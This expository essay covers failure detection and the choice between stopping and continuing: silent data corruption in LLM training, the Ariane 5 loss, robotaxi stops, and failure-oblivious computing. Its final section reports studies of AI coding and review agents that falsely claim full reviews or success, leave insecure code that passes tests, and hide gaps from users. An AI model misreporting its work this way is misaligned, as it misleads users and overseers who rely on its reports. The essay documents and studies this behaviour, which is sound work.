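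*TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors caused by corruption fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and permanently damage the model. The errors that look largest at first are not always the most harmful. This makes it risky for engineers to rely on the loss, the measure of prediction error they watch during training. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first moved by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

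They also compared ways of finding defective GPUs, using devices that ByteDance had confirmed as faulty:

| Method | Share of confirmed defective GPUs detected |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Watching the loss and the size of the gradients | 25% |
| Statistical limits on values in the training software | 50% |
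| Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | 17.5% |
| SDCHunter, which replays the training run | 100% |

The 100% for SDCHunter, ByteDance's own system, is less impressive than it looks, because ByteDance had used SDCHunter to find the defective GPUs in the first place. When the researchers injected artificial faults, it detected 91%, and methods that watch training statistics detected at most 33%. It works as follows:

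1. ByteDance makes the whole training run repeatable. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, so the training software fixes the order of additions and messages. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.
2. If the loss jumps or the program crashes for no clear reason, the system reloads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and divides the GPUs into two halves that process the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model.
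3. If the fingerprints differ, the system works out which group of GPUs is at fault, with a third replay on spare machines if necessary. It removes that group and resumes training from the last verified checkpoint, within an hour.
4. The suspect group then repeats the faulty step alongside a healthy group. The system compares every intermediate result until it finds the first difference, which identifies the defective GPU.

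Comparing fingerprints only between stages adds less than 4% to the running time, while checking after every calculation adds 684%. Closer monitoring can also hide the fault, much as it does with Gray's Heisenbugs. On two of the defective GPUs, it changed the timing enough to lower the error rate.

SDCHunter starts only after something has visibly gone wrong, so it can miss corruption that never disturbs the loss. In Meta's method, spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps, whether or not there are symptoms, and training halts if the results differ. This takes extra hardware and moves a lot of data. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a check that needs fewer resources. It looks for harmful updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. The check worked on models with up to 1.3 billion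 parameters, which is small by current standards. If the defective chip stays in the cluster, it may also make the same error again.

### What a crash would have saved

At the storage company Rubrik, the same fault raised an immediate alarm in some cases but not in others. Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) reports that, from April 2024, a small share of customers' encrypted data would not decrypt. The error appeared only when a program tried to read the data, and there was no record of which machine had encrypted it. Engineers audited thousands of lines of code and fixed several bugs, but none of these could explain the failures.

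They then added a few lines of code that decrypted each encryption key as soon as the program encrypted it. About two months later this check failed, and the engineers identified the machine from the log. The cloud provider had already retired it, so they had to wait for the fault to recur. In mid-2025 they found a faulty machine that was still in service and traced the error to a single processor instruction, which sometimes flipped one bit. The bad instruction had corrupted only the tag used to check that the data is intact, so Rubrik could recover the data and verify it with other checksums.

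When a machine crashes soon after a fault, engineers learn when the fault occurred and on which machine, as they do from Rubrik's check. Without that information, they have to consider every machine and every program that handled the data. At ByteDance, engineers started the same training run ten times from one checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, and when the spikes returned, they came at different steps. A programming mistake would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected hardware. Zheng and colleagues say that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect hardware.

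Zheng and colleagues estimated how much more computing is needed as a defective GPU's errors become rarer. The last two columns give the amount as a share of the computing needed for one full training run.

| How often the error shows | Steps until it shows | Spoiled checkpoints | Retraining | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | about 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1 time in 100 | about 100 | about 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
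| 1 time in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.51% | 290% |

A GPU that gives wrong results every time is almost as easy to deal with as one that crashes, and wastes the equivalent of 0.04% of a training run. One that does so once in 10,000 times wastes the equivalent of nearly three full runs, about 7,000 times as much. Most of that goes to replaying the whole job repeatedly for debugging, which SDCHunter is meant to avoid.

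Even if debugging took no time, discovering a faulty chip late would waste a lot of training. Suppose a crash loses 15 minutes of training. If engineers discover that a chip has been damaging the model for 30 days, they lose 720 hours, as much as they would lose in 2,880 crashes. At one hardware failure every 2.78 hours, that many crashes would take about 11 months. The engineers also need a checkpoint from before the damage, or they have to restart training from the beginning.

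Stored data has the same problem. If a bank's database crashes, the bank can restore last night's backup and reprocess one day's transactions. But if a processor has been writing wrong balances for 31 days and the bank keeps 30 daily backups, every backup contains wrong balances, and staff have to work out which of a month's payments, fees and statements relied on them. Storage systems can also spread the damage by themselves. Many rebuild a lost block of data from the surviving blocks, and Wang and colleagues warn that if one of those is corrupt, the rebuilt block will be too.

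A crash is much less informative if it comes late. At ByteDance, a GPU once wrote wrong values into a table that assigns pieces of text to different parts of the model. The program crashed several steps later, when two lists differed in size. The error message pointed to a line of code that was correct, so the developers suspected a bug.

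## Deciding whether to stop or carry on

Engineers can restart a database or a training run after it halts and lose only some work. Stopping can be much worse when a computer controls something moving.

### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a system can wait without doing harm. A train usually has one, because it can brake to a standstill if its controls fail, and the signals hold back the trains behind it. An aircraft is safe to switch off only on the ground, so its flight controls have to keep working until it lands. Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* gives the example of fighter aircraft that are unstable by design and can go out of control unless they receive correct inputs every 40 to 100 milliseconds. A bank's transaction system can pause for seconds, and staff can usually find and reverse its mistakes later.

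Flight controls therefore have to be fail-operational, but engineers often build them from parts that stop when they fail. The DC-10 airliner had two identical channels for automatic landing, each with duplicated computers that disconnected when they failed. One channel could safely disconnect because the other could finish the landing. The Space Shuttle had to complete its mission after any one computer failure and return safely after any two. A fifth computer ran separately written software, in case a single bug stopped the other four.

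A part of an aircraft can have a safe state even when the aircraft as a whole has none. A jet engine's control system may shut the engine down in flight because the aircraft has at least one other engine. Airlines accept about one such shutdown per million flight hours for each engine.

A safe state can also disappear partway through a task. In a fully automatic landing in zero visibility, the pilot checks the system at 100 feet. If it could no longer keep working after another failure, the pilot abandons the automatic landing and climbs away. Below that height, the system has to keep working until touchdown. Similarly, an AI agent that stops halfway through a task may leave things worse than if it had never started.

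### Where a driverless car should stop

A car can stop almost anywhere, but some places are much safer than others. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Levels 4 and 5, the car must be able to reach this condition without human help, so it has to be fail-operational for a short time and keep driving until it has parked. The standard's examples of backup equipment include a second power supply and a spare computing module.

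The right place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might stop immediately.

Under J3016, stopping in the car's current path can also count as a minimal risk condition. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) objects that this makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the car can manage at the time, any car that can stop will achieve it. The center proposes separating the "attainable" condition from the "expected" one, which is the best that a working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets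 the expectation. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but it doesn't meet the expectation, because the car could have reached the shoulder with working sensors.

The distinction matters for regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists possible end states, from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. In an April 2026 proposal, published in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the regulatory text did not require a report when a car stopped successfully but in an unsafe place. Statistics based on the required reports would leave out the deer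 case.

A stop that is safe for one car may also be unsafe when many cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, according to the company (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused so many requests that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Stanford CIS noted that robotaxis were also blocking one another, which is hard to sort out if the operator treats each car as independent. In November 2026 Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams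 (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

### The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two computers that shut down as their specification required.

The computers belonged to two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's movement and the direction it was pointing. The units had identical hardware and software. The main computer steered with data from the active unit and would switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

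Nearly all the units' software came from Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, which had happened once, in 1989. The function had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The accident then unfolded in under three seconds:

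1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a related number in the alignment function became too large for the 16-bit integer that was supposed to hold it, whose maximum is 32,767. This raised an exception.
2. After any exception, a unit had to report the failure, save the details in permanent memory and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this first.
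3. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
4. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket veered until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow. The boosters came away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

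The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of exception and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

Several assumptions behind fail-stop design were false here, most importantly that the units would fail independently. Both units hit the same bug, as Gray's lockstep process pairs would. The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, which a backup handles well.

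The failed unit also wasn't silent, because it put diagnostic data where the main computer expected measurements. It was supposed to signal its failure as well, but a signal is useful only if the receiver stops using the data.

The rocket couldn't recover from storage either, although the saved details survived the explosion and helped the investigators. The board considered a restart in flight infeasible because the unit would have had great difficulty working out which way the rocket was pointing.

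Finally, the specification treated a unit that raised an exception as no longer fit to use, but both units were healthy. The oversized number came from a function that was no longer needed. The board recommended switching that function off at lift-off and, where feasible, confining an exception to the task that raised it. It also recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending "best effort data".

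### Sending a doubtful value with a label

Best-effort data is also risky, because the receiver may mistake a guess for a measurement. In *Experimental Evaluation of Time-redundant Execution for a Brake-by-wire Application*, Aidemark, Vinter and colleagues describe a way to reduce this risk. In their design for electronic brakes, a computer calculates the braking force twice. If the results differ or a check detects an error, it calculates the force again and sends a result only when two agree. In fault-injection tests, this reduced the share of injected faults that caused a halt from 17.4% to 10.1%, and the share that produced wrong values from 1.73% to 1.15%.

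If there is no time to get two matching results, the computer can send nothing and leave the work to its partner, send a result that only one run produced, or repeat the previous value. Aidemark and colleagues suggest labelling each message as first-class (two results matched), second-class (a single result that was probably unaffected) or third-class (an old value). The receiver can then use a doubtful value when it has nothing better.

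This makes sense for machines that respond slowly to their controls. In an earlier experiment with an engine controller, almost 90% of wrong values had no noticeable effect on the engine, but the same kind of fault could lock the engine at full speed.

### The case for carrying on

Some researchers have gone further and let programs continue through errors with no label. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) applies this to memory errors in C programs, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Ordinary C doesn't check for these errors, so they can crash the program or let an attacker take it over. A safer compiler can add checks that stop the program at the first error.

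Rinard and colleagues kept the checks but changed what happens when one fails. A write outside the permitted memory has no effect, and a read from there returns a made-up value. These values run through the small integers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often because programs use them most. The values vary because a constant one could leave a program in an endless loop. For example, the file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searches past the end of a buffer for a "/" and stops only when it finds one.

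They tested five widely used programs, each with a known memory error:

| Program | Version that stops at an error | Version that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pine (email reader) | Can't start while a message with a troublesome sender's name is in the mailbox | Cuts the name short in the message list, but shows it in full in the message |
| Mutt (email reader) | Exits before the user can do anything | Reports that the troublesome mail folder doesn't exist |
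| Sendmail (email delivery) | Can't start at all | Rejects the malicious address and delivers other mail |
| Apache (web server) | Loses one process, which it replaces | Answers the request correctly |
| Midnight Commander (file manager) | Exits when the user opens a troublesome archive | Shows a link in the archive as broken |

Restarting didn't help Pine, because the message that triggered its error was still in the mailbox. Restarting did help Apache, but replacing processes took time. When Rinard and colleagues flooded Apache with requests that triggered its error, the version that carried on served other users 5.7 times as fast as the version that stopped. They also ran their project's website on the version that carried on, and saw nothing unusual in nine months.

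They attribute these results to short error propagation distances, meaning an error in one request rarely affects the next. In some programs, the lost data had no effect on the result. In others, the made-up or shortened data looked like an ordinary invalid input, which the program could already reject. In Mutt, for example, the shortened folder name didn't match any folder.

This method can replace a known outage with unknown corruption. If Mutt's shortened name had matched another folder, Mutt would have opened the wrong one without warning. In a bank's program, a made-up balance of 0 would lead to the same wrongful $5 fee as a function that swallows a timeout. Rinard and colleagues accept that a program may take a path its programmer never expected, and they consider the method less suitable for numerical work, where one error can spread through most of the results. They also worry that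 developers who rely on it will fix fewer bugs. Their compiler can log each error, but the errors will still go unnoticed if nobody reads the log.

The tests are also better at finding crashes than corruption. The researchers confirmed that Apache answered tens of thousands of test requests correctly and that Sendmail delivered its messages, but they judged the website's responses to visitors partly by the absence of complaints, which would miss any errors the visitors didn't notice.

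The results are a strong argument against letting one bad message disable a whole email reader. But a program can avoid that without making up values, by abandoning only the request that failed, as Armstrong's Erlang server does. This keeps most of the benefit, and the user learns which one it was. Making up values is harder to justify unless nobody can change the program to abandon single requests.

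### A rule for stopping

These cases differ mainly in how much a stop costs compared with a wrong output. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, given everything the checks have found. Using the output has an expected cost of p times the cost of a wrong output. Withholding it has the cost of a stop, whether the output was right or wrong. It is therefore better to stop when

p > cost of stopping ÷ cost of a wrong output

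Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are wrong. A detector catches 90% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

If the detector raises an alarm, the chance that the output is wrong is 90 in 585, or about 15%. Without an alarm, the chance is 10 in 9,415, or about 0.1%. The 15% is far lower than many people would expect from a detector that catches 90% of errors. It is this low because good outputs are so much more common that the 5% of them that trigger false alarms outnumber all the wrong outputs.

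By the rule, stopping on an alarm is worthwhile if a wrong output costs more than 6.5 times as much as a stop (585 ÷ 90). Stopping without an alarm is worthwhile only if a wrong output costs more than about 940 times as much as a stop (9,415 ÷ 10). The next table gives the total cost of three policies for 10,000 outputs, with each stop costing 1.

| Cost of a wrong output | Never stop | Stop on each alarm | Withhold every output |
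|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 605 | 10,000 |
| 6.5 | 650 | 650 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,585 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,585 | 10,000 |

If a bank spends $5 to hold a payment for review and loses $500 on a wrong payment, the ratio of loss to review cost is 100, and the bank should act on every alarm. If a wrong payment costs only $20, the ratio is 4 and the alarms aren't worth acting on. At a ratio of 1,000, even payments that pass the check are too risky to send, so the bank needs a better detector or a person to review every payment.

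The rule also explains why the same fault can call for different responses. If an inertial unit has a healthy partner, stopping does almost no harm. If it is the last working unit on a rocket in flight, stopping loses the rocket, and a wrong output could do no worse. The ratio is then 1, and since no probability exceeds 1, the unit should keep sending its best estimate. The landing system's ratio also rises at 100 feet, because stopping below that height can do serious harm.

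The costs are hard to estimate, especially the cost of a wrong output that nobody notices for a month. But the thresholds of 6.5 and 940 are so far apart that a rough estimate is often good enough.

### When people stop believing the alarm

In the example, 495 of the 585 alarms (about 85%) are false. If each one takes ten minutes to investigate, staff spend 97.5 hours on alarms, including 82.5 on outputs that were fine. After a few weeks, they can reasonably expect the next alarm to be false too. They may begin to dismiss alarms without looking, and eventually someone raises the threshold or switches the check off. At a cost ratio of 100, switching it off raises the total cost from 1,585 to 10,000.

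The people who handle the alarms may also have different incentives from the organisation. An operator loses ten minutes on every alarm, while a customer bears most of the harm from a wrong output. The ratio may therefore be well below 6.5 for the operator, so ignoring the alarm can look sensible to them even when it is a bad decision overall.

Stopping at a real but harmless error can make a program unusable. Sendmail made a harmless memory error every time it checked for mail, so the version that stopped at errors was unusable. Anyone who needed their email would have had to remove the check or fix the bug. A blank line in Midnight Commander's settings file also disabled the version with checks, until the researchers deleted the line.

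As a system becomes more reliable, its alarms are less likely to be correct. If only 0.1% of outputs are wrong and the detector stays the same, it catches 9 errors in 10,000 outputs and still raises about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of alarms are correct, so stopping on an alarm is justified only if a wrong output does more than 56 times as much harm as a stop.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching a few more errors. In the original example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises that share to 65%. Cutting false alarms can be as difficult as choosing the tolerance for a matrix checksum. The F-16 fighter has four flight-control channels whose outputs agree only approximately, and Lala and Harper report that its developers had considerable trouble setting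 limits that avoided nuisance alarms without missing real faults.

A second check that uses few resources can avoid some of that trade-off. Suppose an alarm triggers another detector, equally good and independent of the first, and the system stops only if both raise an alarm. In 10,000 outputs, both detectors flag 81 wrong outputs and about 25 good ones, so about 77% of stops are justified. However, 19 wrong outputs get through instead of 10. At a cost ratio of 100, this is slightly worse than stopping on every first alarm, with a total of about 2,000 plus the cost of the extra checks. Requiring both alarms may still be better if people would otherwise switch the first detector off.

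## How AI agents fail and how often their reports hide it

Responding to alarms helps only if failures trigger them. For a task given to an AI agent, the main alarm is usually the agent's final message, which should make clear whether the work is done. Agents seldom crash, and in many final messages they report unfinished work as finished.

### Why a language model seldom stops by itself

Some older planning programs have a built-in failure signal. A hierarchical task network planner breaks a task into smaller ones, using methods that a person wrote. Suppose a travel agency's planner has two methods for getting a customer from Boston to Lisbon. One requires a free seat on a direct flight, and the other requires free seats on two flights with at least an hour between them. If neither method applies, the planner goes back and changes an earlier choice, such as the departure day. When it runs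 out of choices, it returns "no plan", which is the normal result of a search that finds nothing, so nobody has to add the signal separately.

The signal covers only gaps that the planner's model can express. If nobody wrote a condition about passports, the planner will return a plan for a customer with an expired passport. It will also return "no plan" for an easy trip via New York if nobody wrote a method for leaving from another city. Armstrong's Erlang function has the same limit, since it rejects "jump" but would accept a "load" that the programmer should never have requested.

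A language model has no equivalent of "no plan". It writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Since e^z is positive for any score, every token gets some probability and the probabilities add up to 1, so the model always has a token to pick, whatever the input. If a customer asks about flights on an airline that doesn't exist, the model does the same calculation as for a real one. "I can't find that airline" is also a string of tokens, and the model will write it only if training has made it more likely than an invented timetable. Ending a message also takes a token that the model has learned to produce.

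An agent stops in the right place only if its developers trained the model to do so or built a stop into the harness, such as a time limit or a check on the result. The harness can also make crashes rarer. When a tool fails, a typical harness adds the error message to the model's input and lets the model continue, whereas an ordinary program would have stopped.

Training may even discourage stopping. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so over 1,000 of these questions it can expect about three points, while a model that always admits ignorance gets none. Under this scoring, a wrong answer is exactly as bad as an abstention,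 so the ratio in the stopping rule is 1, as it is for the last working unit on a rocket, and the best policy is never to stop.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 75% sure then gains 0.75 points on average from being right and loses 0.75 from being wrong, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

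The argument carries over easily to agents. A benchmark that only checks whether the finished program works gives no credit for unfinished work, even if the agent admits it is unfinished. But this matters only to the extent that developers use such scores to train or choose models. The argument also explains guesses about the world better than false statements about what the agent has just done, since the agent usually has a record of its actions in its context.

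### Agent failures in the taxonomy

The 2004 vocabulary covers the main ways in which an agent can fail to deliver:

| Event | What the user receives | Domain | Signalled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing, or an error from the harness | Halt | Yes, if something reports the crash |
| Timeout | Nothing by the deadline | Halt or late timing | Yes, by the harness's clock |
| Refusal | A message that the agent won't do the task | Halt | Yes, by the model |
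| Abstention | A message that the agent can't answer or finish | Halt | Yes, by the model |
| Wrong result | Finished-looking work that is wrong | Content | Only if a check catches it or the report warns of it |
| False success report | A claim about work the agent didn't do | Content | No |

A refusal is a failure only if the task is part of the agent's function, so an agent that refuses to help a burglar is working correctly. If an agent refuses to audit its own company's billing software, it has failed, but the company can see the refusal and work around it.

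A wrong result and a false success report often occur together, but they are separate failures. Suppose an agent changes an airline's booking page and reports that it couldn't test the change. The page may be broken, but the airline knows it needs testing. If the agent instead reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them, the report is false even if the page works.

An agent's final message is part of its service and is also supposed to signal failure. A false report of success is therefore a missed alarm, in addition to the original failure in the work.

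### How many failures give no error

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. In about 75% of failures, the system finished without an explicit error but returned an answer that was incomplete, too vague or factually wrong. Exceptions made up 6.4% of failures and timeouts 1.9%. Another 16% were empty answers, which seem to count as explicit errors.

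These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the systems fail. This part of the study concentrates on three of the suite's 12 systems. All three answer questions, and they ran on small models that are now well out of date. Among these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when uncertain, while GPT-4o mini tended to give complete answers with wrong facts.

The 75% also depends on the judge, GPT-4o mini. In one case a system output an apology and an explanation that its tools could not answer the question, which is plainly an abstention. Ma and colleagues had other models classify this output, and one labelled it an empty answer and another a wrong fact. If GPT-4o mini also misclassified abstentions, some of the 75% were failures that the system did signal.

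Passing tests doesn't rule out an unsignalled failure. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related programming tasks to each of seven agent frameworks, for 1,050 runs. They excluded 20 runs that crashed, timed out or produced incomplete output. In the remaining 1,030, they confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the functional checks but was insecure.

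In one task, a program built a command from outside input and ran it, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. Overall, the agent left out a necessary defence in 48% of the 170 cases, added one that was too weak in 21%, and introduced a new vulnerability in the remaining 31%.

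Adding a reviewing agent didn't help much in these cases. Multi-agent frameworks produced 115 of the 170 failures, and in 87 of those a reviewing agent failed to catch the problem. Bai and colleagues used only GPT-4o mini and chose tasks to find varied kinds of failure, so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code.

Agents can also fail visibly, especially when their harness, the ordinary code around the language model, is new. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build other agents from written requirements. The researchers tested the agents built from scratch by running them on new cases, and 157 of 270 runs (58%) failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. These failures came from untested harness code, and the language model was no more likely to halt than usual.

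Loud failures made up a smaller share of failures when the coding agents added features to an existing product, whose harness already worked. Of 33 additions they delivered, 28 left some of the new capabilities missing, unused or only partly working. One of these, an extension to the documentation-writing program OpenWiki, passed every validity check and reported the run complete, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every test.

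Reading the code would not have exposed many of these problems. A language model graded the source code of the agents built from scratch. Excluding those built by the weakest coding agent, the agents that scored zero in use averaged 44.2 for their code, and the rest averaged 45.8.

### Reviews that skip files

When an agent reviews a set of files, researchers can check part of its report exactly, because the log records every file the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used this check to test 12 models on five reviews. The agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release.

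The agents could have finished, since the files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once and the tools worked. The instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. Each model did each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so there were 1,140 runs.

A file counted as read if the agent, or any helper agent it had delegated work to, saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file completely in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another language model then compared each report with the list of unread files. Of the 774 reports, 409 claimed a complete review, 213 didn't mention the gap and 152 admitted it. So 622 of them, or 80.4%, misled the user.

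| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
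| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The ranking depends on whether omissions count as misleading. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims but usually didn't mention that the review was incomplete, while Opus 5 always either admitted this or denied it. An omission does much the same harm as a false claim, because someone deciding whether to repeat a review needs to know about the gap. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely to admit that a review was incomplete.

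The agents' claims to have read everything were unreliable here. They made 409 false claims of a full review and read from every file in only 366 runs. Even if the reports from all 366 of those runs claimed a full review, only 47% of such claims would be true.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a security hole that a reader could identify only by connecting several files. Agents that read from every file missed 32% of the defects, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their users had a reason to look again. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 2% when they hadn't, so the misses came mostly from evidence they hadn't seen, not from the false claims.

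In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited helper agents. Requiring helpers raised the number of complete reviews but did not make the reports more honest. When a review was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Delegation adds another source of error, because a helper's false claim can pass straight into the final report.

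The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and scattered the evidence because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. On the other hand, the lenient standard misses a lot of skimming, because an agent that read one line of each file counted as having covered them all. Agents saw every line in only 19% of runs.

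### Reports in everyday programming

Reports on ordinary work are false less often, but still often enough to matter. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from recorded conversations between programmers and coding agents and compared the claims in each with the log of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

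This standard is broader than the one for skipped files and includes miscounts and unproven explanations as well as false claims of success. To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that an agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. A few claims fall into more than one category.

| Problem | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
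| Overstated success | 69% | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the change to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13% | An agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | An agent reported a fix as deployed and healthy, but the health check described the previous version |

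The agents had done real work before making many of these claims. The 225 tests did pass, and the old version was healthy. In another case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung at the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest it would have been more accurate to report the test result and add that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

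Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded computing time. The median time was under six minutes, so a few long cases account for much of the average. These figures cover only the cases that someone noticed. If nobody challenges a false report, the next programmer or agent may rely on it.

The 37% figure comes from the sessions of programmers who work on public projects and agreed to be logged. Company projects may differ, and abandoned sessions may be missing from the data. Yang and colleagues also left claims unresolved when they couldn't settle them from the log, so the count may omit some false claims.

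They then built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims against a baseline in which the same model simply looked for unfaithful claims. The published rates imply roughly these numbers:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims caught, of about 480 | 420 (87%) | 290 (60%) |
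| False or unsupported claims missed | 60 | 195 |
| False alarms, of about 1,870 sound claims | 40 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the combined measure the researchers prefer, and the baseline scored 80.42%. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from being too strict. For example, when an agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file, FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed, although such installations normally create it.

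As with any detector, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common errors are. It was 91% in this test, where about one claim in five was bad, but it would be about 28% if only one in a hundred were. The detector and the people who labelled the claims may also make some of the same mistakes, which the test can't reveal.

### When an agent admits failure

An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. For AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues checked coding agents' final reports against the records of their work. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building new agents and 3 of 19 on improving existing ones. All nine claimed completion, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure was contradicted.

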